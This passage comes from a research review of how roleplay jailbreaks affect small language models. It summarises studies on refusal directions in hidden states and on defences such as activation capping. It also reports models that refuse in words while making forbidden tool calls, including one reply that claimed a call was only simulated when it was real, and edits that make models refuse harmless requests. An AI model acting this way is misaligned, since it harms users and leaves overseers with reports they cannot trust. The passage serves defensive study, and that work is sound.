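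The measure was the share of replies that were not refusals, which can include replies that gave no harmful help. Even so, the finding is a reason not to conclude too much from one model and a few templates. Developers usually release a single training run, and a second run of the same recipe might be vulnerable to different templates. The overall rate varies less. A single model's rate typically differed by about 3.4 percentage points from the average for models trained on the same data, so the 34-point gap between Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B is far too large to be explained by chance variation between runs.

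### Whether size matters

The surveys reach different conclusions about how size affects security. Yi and colleagues conclude that smaller models tend to be less secure, and that the trend is clearer under jailbreaks than with plain requests. In their own figures, however, jailbreaks succeed more often against larger models within the two families where several sizes are comparable. Under nested fiction, the success rate in Qwen2.5 rises from 28% at 0.5 billion parameters to 52% at 1.5 billion and 76% at 3 billion, and in Llama 3.2 it doubles between 1 and 3 billion. The average over all five jailbreak methods also rises with size in both families.

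Wang and colleagues found almost no relation. They calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1 and measure whether models that rank higher on one quantity also rank higher on another. These are some of the results for the 59 models:

| Type of request | Correlation of success rate with size | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | −0.21 | −0.71 |
| Human-written template | +0.09 | −0.33 |
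| Automatically rewritten template (AutoDAN) | +0.44 | +0.36 |
| Gradual escalation over several turns (Crescendo) | +0.41 | +0.54 |

Neither of the first two correlations with size is statistically distinguishable from zero. The larger survey's well-known conclusion that ability is a "double-edged sword" is based on the last two rows and on another automated attack, where more capable models were jailbroken more often. Against ready-made human templates, more capable models were if anything slightly safer, and the correlation is borderline significant.

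This is consistent with the idea that a model must understand a framing before it can be misled by it. More capable models tend to come from developers who also do more safety training, which would explain the strong negative correlation for plain requests. With templates, the added safety training and the better understanding of the framing may partly cancel out. An attack that adapts to the model's replies, or tries many versions, gives a capable model more chances to be misled, while a model that doesn't understand the framing may stay confused however often the attack changes.

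Pal tested a much wider range of sizes and found that the rate with templates fell steeply as models grew. In Qwen2.5, it fell from 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. In the Llama family, it fell from 65.6% at 1 billion to 53.8% at 3 billion and 17.4% at 70 billion. Below 7 billion parameters, however, the trend depends largely on confused replies. With all of these subtracted, Qwen2.5's rate is 39.7% at 0.5 billion and 38.9% at 7 billion. The largest models still have lower rates after the subtraction, but Pal ran the small models locally in compressed form and reached the large ones through an outside service, which may have had its own filters. The large Llama is also from a different generation than the small ones.

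*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found a correlation of −0.64 between model size and attack success rate, which is not significant with so few models. Attacks succeeded against Mistral 7B 62.0% of the time, twice the rate for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. HarmBench's earlier tests of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters found no size effect within model families.

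Some of this disagreement would disappear if vulnerability first rose with size, as models became able to follow a framing, and then fell as refusals became more reliable. Qwen3 in the larger survey fits that pattern. With templates, the attack success rate was 17.4% at 0.6 billion parameters, 36.0% at 1.7 billion, 26.6% at 4 billion and 21.1% at 14 billion. However, one family is weak evidence, and only the initial rise clearly exceeds the noise. In StableLM 2, the larger model refused plain requests far more often, but templates removed most of that advantage. The 12-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 18.6% of plain requests, against 75.7% for the 1.6-billion chat model, but with templates the figures were 53.1% and 59.1%.

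The household with the 4-billion-parameter hub can tell very little from the parameter count about how well its model resists jailbreaks. The larger survey covers eight models with 3.8 to 4 billion parameters, and the success rate of jailbreak templates against them ranges from 3.4% for Phi-4-mini to 36.0% for MiniCPM3-4B.

### What training contributes

If size explains so little, differences in training are the obvious alternative. But the evidence for particular causes is weaker than it looks, because researchers mostly have to compare models that companies have already released. Wang and colleagues call their own analysis of causes largely observational.

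The amount of pretraining text had the strongest correlation with how often models gave harmful answers to human templates, at −0.52. Models that had seen more text gave fewer harmful answers, with or without templates. More text might help a model recognise a harmful request in an unusual form. But the models with the most text also tend to be newer and to come from companies with large safety teams, and a correlation across released models cannot separate these explanations.

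#### Preference training for helpfulness

Some developers release a model after supervised fine-tuning and again after further training with DPO. Comparing the two versions controls for most differences in architecture and pretraining data.

| Model | Plain requests, before → after DPO | Templates, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2B | 18.6% → 45.7% | 36.0% → 54.3% |
| H2O-Danube-1.8B | 61.4% → 60.0% | 39.1% → 53.4% |
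| H2O-Danube2-1.8B | 41.4% → 51.4% | 38.9% → 58.0% |

In all three pairs, harmful answers to templated requests became 14 to 19 percentage points more common. The effect on plain requests was less consistent, and it was almost absent in the first H2O model, so a test using only plain requests could have missed the change.

Replies after DPO often began with a refusal and then complied. Wang and colleagues suggest that the preference data rewarded helpful conversation and contained too few cases where refusing was the better answer. If helpful answers win nearly every comparison, training may weaken refusals learned at an earlier stage. This explanation would also fit the competing-objectives account of roleplay jailbreaks.

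Three pairs from two developers are limited evidence, and the developers may have changed other things between versions. The problem seems to be general-purpose preference data with too few refusals, not DPO itself. Meta used DPO together with safety data for Llama 3.2, and Microsoft used DPO for Phi-4-mini, and both models have low jailbreak rates with these templates. Neither survey trained the same model with and without refusal examples, which would test this directly.

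#### Learning from a larger model

Distillation trains a small model on answers that a larger one generated. DeepSeek used it to pass on the step-by-step reasoning of its large R1 model. In the smaller survey, DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to 47.4% of plain requests and 44% of requests set in nested fiction. For Meta's Llama 3 chat model of the same size, the corresponding rates were 5.9% and 6%. This comparison cannot show whether distillation removed refusals or the distilled model never learned them.

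The larger survey allows a better comparison, between three 1.5-billion-parameter models distilled from the same family of teacher models. The survey's attacks succeeded an average of 28.9% of the time against DeepSeek's version, which was trained on general reasoning. Its reasoning nearly always began with how to fulfill the request, without addressing whether to do so. The other two, STAR1 and RealSafe-R1, were trained on examples that included reasoning about safety, and the attacks' average success rates against them were 6.7% and 1.6%.

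This is good evidence that a model of 1.5 billion parameters is large enough to learn to refuse under many kinds of attack. But the survey contained only harmful questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored zero, and the low rates don't show whether the models still answer harmless questions. The three averages combine all the attacks and do not isolate roleplay. Wang and colleagues also did not train the models themselves, so the training sets may differ in more than their safety content.

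#### Compression and longer context

Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory, which makes it attractive for phones and home hubs. Researchers can compare the quantized model directly with the original, which makes this the best-controlled comparison here.

Both surveys tested three common methods of quantization, which compresses a model, and neither found that it clearly weakened resistance. Yi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Wang and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5 series. In the larger survey, the jailbreak success rate fell slightly, by 15.9% with the best method. Wang and colleagues think compression may filter out irrelevant signals that jailbreaks exploit. But compression can also make a model slightly less able, so the success rate could again have fallen because the model was confused rather than safer. These results cover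 one model series and may not hold for others, but they give no reason to avoid quantization on safety grounds. Quantization also doesn't make a weak model safe. Wang and colleagues compressed four models to 4 bits and ran them on a phone, and harmful requests typed by hand still succeeded.

The size of a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, may also matter. Microsoft released Phi-3-mini in two versions, with windows of about 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. With human templates, the success rate was 15.7% for the first and 29.1% for the second, while the plain rates were close, at 14.3% and 17.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a short-context model might cut off or forget part of a long jailbreak. It is unlikely that anything was cut off here, since a jailbreak of average length in Shen and colleagues' collection would fit easily into either version. More probably,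 the additional training on long texts made the model better at keeping track of a framing, or weakened its refusals in some other way. A single pair of models is not enough to tell which of these happened.

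## What roleplay changes inside a model

A roleplay framing may work by disguising a request so that the model no longer represents it as harmful, or the model may still represent it as harmful and answer anyway. The model's replies can't distinguish between these explanations, but researchers can look for the difference in open-weight models by reading the activations computed while producing a reply. For most of the roleplay framings measured, the activations fit the second explanation better.

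### Hidden states and directions

A language model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, the token's hidden state. The state passes through a stack of layers (32 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1), each of which adds to it. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, never later ones, and a feed-forward network then works on each token's state separately. The last tokens before a reply are the chat template's markers that open the assistant's turn. Their states can draw on the whole prompt, and the model uses the last marker's state to pick the first token of its reply.

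No single number in a hidden state has to mean anything, so researchers look for directions, which are combinations of all the numbers. The simplest way to find one is to run the model on many harmful and many harmless requests, average the hidden states of each group at the same layer and position, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Differences between individual requests tend to cancel out in the averages, which leaves whatever consistently separates the two groups. That may be harmfulness, but it may also be length or punctuation if the groups differ in those. Researchers can then measure how far any new state lies along r, or add r to a state and see how the reply changes.

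### From one refusal direction to several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used averages over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a direction at every layer and every template token after the instruction, then kept the one that best controlled refusals on separate examples. Adding this refusal direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma declined, saying the information could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction made the models answer harmful requests. These results include two models small enough to run on a phone, Qwen 1.8B and Gemma 2B.

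Models refuse most harmful requests, so the direction could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by studying harmful instructions that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses, using chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. At the last token of the instruction, the hidden state of an accepted harmful instruction was close to those of other harmful instructions. At the last token of the whole prompt, it was close to those of harmless instructions that the model also accepted. The hidden state therefore seems to reflect harmfulness at the first position and whether the model will refuse at the second.

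Each position gives its own direction, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between them (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so to separate their effects, the researchers asked the model whether a request to make a cake could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

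In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that the model's "No" is not a refusal, because it answers the question. The reply conceded much of this and described "refusal direction" as a name for what the direction does, which may be little more than producing the words models use when they refuse.

Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally weaken the refusal signal, but that some kinds leave the harmfulness signal strong. *HARC* (2026) reports this pattern for DAN, the unrestricted character from 2023, which suppresses the refusal signal and leaves the harmfulness signal intact while the model reads the prompt. Both signals are strong once the reply is under way, but by then the model is already complying. PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request, does nearly the reverse, suppressing the harmfulness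 signal while the refusal signal stays active. An explanation that fits DAN may therefore not fit other jailbreaks.

The harmfulness direction also needs careful controls. Chang and colleagues computed one in the same way for each of their 75 pretraining runs of 1-billion-parameter models. In 71 of them, the last token of the instruction could explain the readings. For example, if harmless requests end in a full stop more often than harmful ones, the direction may partly measure whether a request ends in a full stop.

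Later work found more than one refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime, to answer an incomplete question or to do something the model cannot do. In Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, the similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests by similar amounts, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusal. Suppressing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30–50% of the requests that it should decline on other grounds. The unedited model refused 50% of these requests because Joad and colleagues had balanced the test set that way. Much of this kind of refusal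 therefore does not depend on the safety direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

One of the weaker directions in a model's hidden states may be specific to fiction. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to refuse jailbreaks and studied how its hidden states changed. One dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and several weaker ones responded to features such as role-playing or a hypothetical story. In a worked example, the direction that responded most to words marking a text as fiction contributed slightly negatively to the dominant direction in a later layer. This is consistent with fiction making refusal less likely, but the example uses a single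 hand-written prompt.

### Measuring what a framing weakens

The component study by Chowdhury and colleagues, which separated persona, scenario and response rules, also measured hidden states under roleplay. Each harmful request has a benign counterpart on the same topic and in the same form, and both go into the same framing. Subtracting the average state for the benign requests from the average for the harmful ones removes whatever the framing does to both. The difference that remains is the contrast. Let r be the contrast for plain requests and d the contrast for framed ones. The projection score is the inner product of the two divided by the squared length of r:

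score = ⟨d, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

A score of 1 means the framed contrast is as strong as the plain contrast along the plain contrast's direction, and a score of 0 means the framed contrast has no component along that direction.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and the plain contrast were (4, 0), with a squared length of 16. If the framed contrast at the request is (3, 1), the inner product is 4 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 12 and the score is 12/16 = 0.75. If the framed contrast at the start of the answer is (0.4, 1), the inner product is 1.6 and the score is 0.10. The second number makes no difference to either score, because the plain contrast has nothing in that position. A low score therefore doesn't mean that harmful and benign requests have become indistinguishable, only that they no longer differ much in the way they did without the framing. (The toy case uses one plain contrast for both positions,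 whereas the study computes one for each.)

Chowdhury and colleagues took only requests that a model refused when asked plainly, and divided them by whether the refusal survived the framing. These are the scores for AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of the layers:

| Model | Request, refusal lost | Request, refusal kept | Start of answer, refusal lost | Start of answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
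| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.76 | none kept | 0.07 | none kept |

The score at the request is about the same whether or not the model goes on to refuse. In the three models that kept some refusals, it is 0.75–0.80 when the refusal is lost. The score at the start of the answer is far lower and depends on the outcome, at 0.09–0.14 when the refusal is lost and 0.26–0.30 when it is kept. On HarmBench, these start-of-answer ranges are 0.17–0.25 and 0.35–0.40. Gemma shows the same pattern, so the removal of the system message in the other models cannot fully explain it.

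The scores are low because the framed contrast is shorter than the plain one and points in a different direction. In Llama on AdvBench, when the refusal was lost, the framed contrast was 29% as long as the plain one at the start of the answer, compared with 99% at the request. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.47 at the start of the answer and 0.81 at the request.

Part of the gap between the two positions arises because the response rules come after the request, and later text cannot affect the states of earlier tokens. Only the persona and the scenario could therefore have changed the score at the request. Comparing lost and kept refusals at the start of the answer avoids this problem, but the comparison depends on few examples. Gemma kept only 67 refusals on AdvBench across the four framings, 54 of them in the historical case study. The difference between lost and kept refusals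 remained when Chowdhury and colleagues measured both groups against the same plain contrast and left out framings with few kept refusals.

Models do not start refusing at a fixed score. The requests that Llama stopped refusing under the historical case study averaged 0.26, higher than the 0.15 average for the five it still refused under the military briefing. Refusal therefore also depends on something this score does not measure.

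### Putting the refusal back

Measurements like these show only correlation. To test for a causal effect, Chowdhury and colleagues edited the hidden states at the start of the answer without changing the prompt. Their "repair" edit adds the missing part of the contrast, r − d, to the hidden states of framed harmful requests. In the toy case, r − d would be (4, 0) − (0.4, 1) = (3.6, −1).

At its best settings, repair made Llama refuse every request it had stopped refusing, under all four framings and on both benchmarks. Gemma refused 76% to 100% of such requests and Qwen2.5 refused 71% to 100%, depending on the framing and benchmark. In Qwen3, repair raised refusals of AdvBench requests by 99.2 percentage points under the red-team exercise but by only 0.2 points under the military briefing. All these figures are the best results from a search over many layers and strengths, and the direction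 was tested on the same requests used to derive it. Such an edit can therefore restore refusal, but these tests don't measure how well it would work on new requests.

A second edit had a fairer test and revealed a cost. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated how adding the scenario to the response rules changes the hidden states on average, then reversed that change for 258 requests that had not supplied the average. They did the same for the benign counterparts. The figures are changes in percentage points, averaged over two framings and two layers:

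| Model | Harmful compliance | Refusals of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | −54.5 | +33.5 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | −71.7 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | −36.5 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | −13.2 | +0.3 |

The edit reduced harmful compliance most in Gemma, but it also did the most damage there, making the model refuse nearly 90% of the benign requests. The large drop in harmful compliance is therefore weak evidence that Gemma was telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

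Llama's average combines two very different results. In one layer, the edit lowered harmful compliance by 25 to 31 points and raised benign refusals by about one point at most. In the next layer, it lowered harmful compliance by 71 to 91 points but raised benign refusals by 66 to 67. A more selective edit may therefore be possible, at least in this model, but it would have a smaller effect.

Because the prompt stayed the same, these experiments are good evidence that the states at the start of the answer influence whether a model refuses, but much weaker evidence about how roleplay causes compliance. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that roleplay weakens a "safety relay", their term for a proposed link that carries information about harm from the request to the reply. But a strong enough push towards refusal will produce refusals whatever the original cause of compliance was, as the yoga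 example showed. The rise in refusals of benign requests suggests that the second edit was partly a push of this kind.

In finer experiments on Llama, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the output of three attention heads in one layer with the output the same heads give when the scenario is absent. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points, and replacing the output of random groups of heads did not have this effect. The reverse replacement, which put the heads' output from a prompt with the scenario into one without it, raised harmful compliance by only 20.5 points, so these heads cause some of the scenario's effect but probably not all of it. The researchers also looked for later parts of the model that the heads act through, but the candidates did no better than controls, so the pathway from framing to compliance is still unknown. Most of the 258 requests had also appeared in earlier stages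 of the analysis, so the test was not fully independent.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for where a character appears in a model's hidden states. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, from reviewer and lawyer to ghost and leviathan. For each role, it answered the same 240 questions under five different system prompts. The researchers used a judge model to remove replies in which the model had not taken on the role. They then averaged the hidden states over the remaining replies to get a vector for each role.

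The roles differed most along one dimension, which was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were at one end, and reviewers, analysts and consultants were at the other. The models' ordinary replies, with no role assigned, were almost at the extreme of the reviewers' end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average internal state for ordinary replies minus its average state for roles it had fully adopted. A state's position on this axis measures how close the model is to its usual assistant character.

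A persona prompt can move a model a long way along this axis. In one conversation, Qwen was told to play an information broker involved in insider trading. It moved away from the assistant end and gave the unethical information the user asked for. Ordinary how-to questions later brought it back, and it then refused a harmful request in half of the reruns. In a larger experiment, the model answered a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful one. The further it had moved from the assistant end, the more often its second answer was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The character also matters. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

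Activation capping uses the axis as a defence. Despite its name, it sets a minimum. If h is a hidden state, v the axis scaled to length 1 and τ the minimum, the new state is

h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

With a minimum of 5, a state that measures 2 along the axis moves up to 5, and one that measures 7 is unchanged. Lu and colleagues set the minimum at the 25th percentile of the positions in their role experiments, which is close to the average for ordinary replies. They applied it at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

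The test of capping used 1,100 combinations of persona and harmful question from Shah and colleagues' work on persona modulation. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. It did not lower overall performance on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly.

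That is a better trade-off than the second edit achieved in Gemma, but after a 60% reduction from such high rates, roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks still work. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum using results from these same tests, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. None of the four capability tests measures how well a capped model plays a harmless character. In the insider-trading conversation, the capped Qwen still accepted the role and steered the user towards legal alternatives. This is encouraging, though limited, evidence from a single conversation for an owner who wants the model to play a pirate or a butler.

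Capping might do less against the framings in the component study, which cast the model as a professional, such as a threat analyst. Analysts are already near the assistant end of the axis, so these framings may hardly move the model and leave little for a minimum to correct. This is an inference from where the roles lie on the axis, and the two studies used different models and prompts.

The smallest model in the work on the axis has 27 billion parameters, and the capping results come from models with 32 and 70 billion, so those results do not show that capping would work in the household's 4-billion-parameter hub. Capping may also need separate settings for each language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that minimums calculated from English replies do not carry over to other languages in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

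Smaller models show signs of something related. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B and confirmed their main findings in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a hidden state into a small number of recurring features. The model replied as itself, played one of four characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) or wrote a story about other people. When it played a character, it kept many of the features of its ordinary replies. In one middle layer, the played characters shared 44 of the selected features with the assistant, while the stories shared only 7. Strengthening certain features made the model return to its assistant manner even after it had begun to reply in character.

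This suggests that asking a small model to be a butler and asking it to write about one may put it in quite different internal states. Played characters and stories also shared an "immersive" state that was usually absent from ordinary replies, which Danilov and colleagues regard as a counterpart of movement along the Assistant Axis. But their conversations were emotional rather than harmful, so the study does not show which request would weaken a refusal more.

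## Why a refusal in words may not stop a tool call

A model can refuse a request in its reply and still make the forbidden tool call in the same exchange. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, February 2026) introduced a benchmark that counts how often this happens. The six models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are far larger than anything that would run on a home hub, but later studies found the same behavior in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

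### Refusing and acting in the same exchange

Each model worked as an assistant in six simulated workplaces, such as a drug trial, a school and a law firm, with four or five tools and records containing planted personal data. For each workplace, Cartagena and Teixeira wrote seven requests for data that the user had no right to see. The user gave the model a persona in two of them, claimed authority or an emergency in others, and simply asked in one. Using three versions of the system message and several repetitions, they collected 17,420 usable results, including 3,887 from legitimate requests. They report no separate rates for the persona requests.

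Cartagena and Teixeira used small programs to check the name and arguments of every tool call against the workplace's rules, and text patterns to detect a refusal in the final reply. Their measure, GAP, counts exchanges in which the model attempted a forbidden call but refused in its final reply and disclosed none of the planted data there. Under a neutral system message, this happened in 21% of GPT-5.2's exchanges and in 2% to 8% of the other models'.

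A low GAP rate can be misleading, because a model that never refuses scores zero. The share of written refusals that came with a forbidden call is more informative. When the system message encouraged tool use, that share was 79.3% for GPT-5.2 (211 of 266 refusals) and 7.2% for Claude. Written refusals with forbidden calls were rarer when the system message told the models to check authorisation first, but 219 cases remained across the six models. Almost half came from the law firm, where talk of privilege and confidentiality seems to prompt written refusals without preventing the call.

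Some of these cases may be less bad than they look. Tool calls come before the final reply, so a model may have looked up a record and then declined to pass it on, which still keeps the record from the user. If the tool call opened a front door, though, the door is already open when the model refuses.

A model can also avoid forbidden calls by rarely using tools. Under the neutral system message, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of exchanges, but it made no call of any kind in 74%. Among exchanges with at least one call, only 24% of Claude's were free of forbidden ones, compared with 11% to 15% for the other models. These rates are low partly because the benchmark counted any call to a data-access tool as forbidden in four of the six workplaces, which left few permitted calls.

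### What blocking the calls changed

Cartagena and Teixeira also ran every request with software that blocked forbidden calls, returned a denial to the model and removed personal data from the tools' results. Under the neutral system message, the share of exchanges in which a model made a forbidden call and then revealed planted data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without the software. The attempt rate changed by at most 4.5 points in any model, and the study could reliably detect only changes of about 10 points or more.

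Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that enforcement had no detectable deterrent effect. But the experiment gave deterrence little chance to appear, because a model had no information about the blocking until the software denied a call, and by then the attempt already counted against it. The more useful result is that blocking limited the damage even though the model's own behaviour did not improve. If the software behind the front-door lock checked who was asking, the door would stay shut whether or not the hub's model refused.

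### Requests refused in chat but carried out with tools

GAP looks for a refusal and a forbidden call in one exchange. A related measure, conditioned divergence, compares two exchanges. Researchers first put a harmful request to a model in ordinary chat, then give it a matched version of the request along with tools. Conditioned divergence is

(requests refused in chat whose tool version yields a forbidden call) / (requests refused in chat)

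Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests in chat. With tools, it makes a forbidden call for 15 of those 60, so its conditioned divergence is 15/60, or 25%. The 40 requests it didn't refuse in chat don't affect the figure, so a model cannot change its score simply by refusing more or less often. A model counts as diverging if it refuses a request in chat but complies when it has tools, even if it writes no refusal in the tool version.

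Gupta and colleagues introduced this measure in October 2026 with a set of 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request came in a chat version, an ordinary tool version and a tool version with jailbreak-style pressure, which gave 384 matched groups per model. They tested five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence, ordinary tool prompts | Divergence, added pressure |
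|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R, 7 billion | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Qwen3 and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, so they would have looked equally safe in a chat test. But Qwen3's divergence was more than twice Llama's.

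A model's refusals in chat do partly predict its behaviour with tools. The published figures imply that Llama made an unsafe call for about 48% of the requests it had not refused in chat, and 23% of those it had. For Qwen3 the rates were about 62% and 52%, so its chat refusals predicted very little.

Command R's low divergence is weak evidence that it is safe. The model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Across all five models, 73% to 100% of the harmful requests that led to a tool call led to an unsafe one. The models therefore differ much more in how readily they call tools than in how safely they use them.

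The chat and tool prompts also differ in wording. The chat prompts never mention tools, whereas the tool prompts often name the one to use, which could itself encourage a call. Gupta and colleagues therefore do not attribute the whole difference in results to the tools. They also recorded the calls without running them, so some might have failed in a real system. In one transcript, the call to retrieve a patient's record used an identification number that the model had made up.

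### Pressure, roles and reminders

Added pressure raised divergence by 14 percentage points in Qwen3 and 6 in Mistral, left it unchanged in Llama and Command R, and lowered it slightly in Gemma. Each figure is uncertain by up to 9 points either way, so only Qwen3's increase is clearly large. Most of the divergence already occurred under ordinary tool prompts.

One of the four phrasings in the data included roleplay, and the others were direct, indirect and highly structured requests. Gupta and colleagues report no separate rates for roleplay, so their results cannot show whether a role makes divergence worse. Two of their transcripts do show a role leading to a forbidden call. In one, the prompt cast Gemma as a company's general counsel with full access. Gemma refused and wrote that it had only simulated the tool call and would not execute it, but its output contained a real call for a privileged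 file. In the other, the role was a senior physician, and Gemma requested the restricted record without objection.

Results for pressure were similarly uneven in a simulated bank. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) told Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B never to transfer more than $1,000 at once or split a payment to get around the limit. Without tools, Llama never broke the rules in its text. Mistral broke them in up to 18% of cases in some categories, although the study's summary describes both models as fully compliant. The table shows how often each model attempted or made a forbidden transfer once it had the tools.

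| Type of request | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requiring arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claiming administrative authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describing an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Claims of authority and emergencies made Mistral break the rules more often and Llama less often. The most effective framing for both models only gave the transfer a harmless-sounding name.

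Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of the arithmetic cases when the bank blocked them, but completed them in only 41% when the bank let them through. They interpret the difference as risk that counting only completed violations would miss. The 41% figure comes from the setting without blocking, so it can't be used to calculate how many violations blocking prevented.

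*Same Intent, Different Actions* (Kim, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on 52 harmful tasks, each written in Korean in six social tones. Without tools, a rule-based scorer found no unsafe replies. With tools, the rate of unsafe actions ranged from 0% to 15.4% and was highest for urgent wording in all three models. But the urgent wording also told the model to skip checks. In a follow-up without that instruction, the difference between urgent and neutral requests was not statistically significant.

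In Kim's tests with neutral wording, the 8-billion-parameter model took no unsafe actions, but it also completed only 11.5% of the harmless tasks. When the user claimed authority, it completed 78.8% of the harmless tasks and took unsafe actions in 1.9% of the harmful ones. The claim seems to have made the model more willing to act in general, so it probably avoided unsafe actions under neutral wording partly through inaction.

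Safety reminders help, but not reliably. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, a system message with explicit safety rules lowered divergence under ordinary tool prompts from 25% to 3% in Gemma, from 37% to 11% in Llama, from 63% to 39% in Qwen3 and from 8% to 4% in Command R. Mistral, one of the two smallest models, barely changed, from 25% to 23%. The household's rule about guests is also a system-message instruction, and the owner can't predict from these results how well a particular model will follow it.

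### How visible tools lower refusal

The studies so far compare a chat with a tool-using session, and the two differ in several ways at once. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated these differences in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They tested eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public benchmark for tool-using models.

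They began with a plain chat that asked for an answer in prose. Next they added agent wording, a system message telling the model that it was an autonomous assistant with tools, without actually supplying any. They then supplied the tools, including those needed for the harmful task, while still asking for an answer in prose. They tested this with and without a line in the system message urging the model to act through its tools. Finally, they asked the model outright to make the call. These are the refusal rates:

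| Model | Plain chat | Agent wording | Tools visible | Tools visible, use urged | Told to call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Ministral 3, 8 billion | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
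| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |

Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference, but refusals fell in every model once tools were visible, even though the request still asked for prose. Tools are always visible to a home hub's model, including when a guest asks for a story about a butler. The study did not test stories, but its results suggest that the hub's model may be less likely to refuse from the start of such a conversation than a chat test would indicate.

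Model size again explains little. When told to make the tool call, the larger Llama model refused far more often than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models refused less often than their smaller versions.

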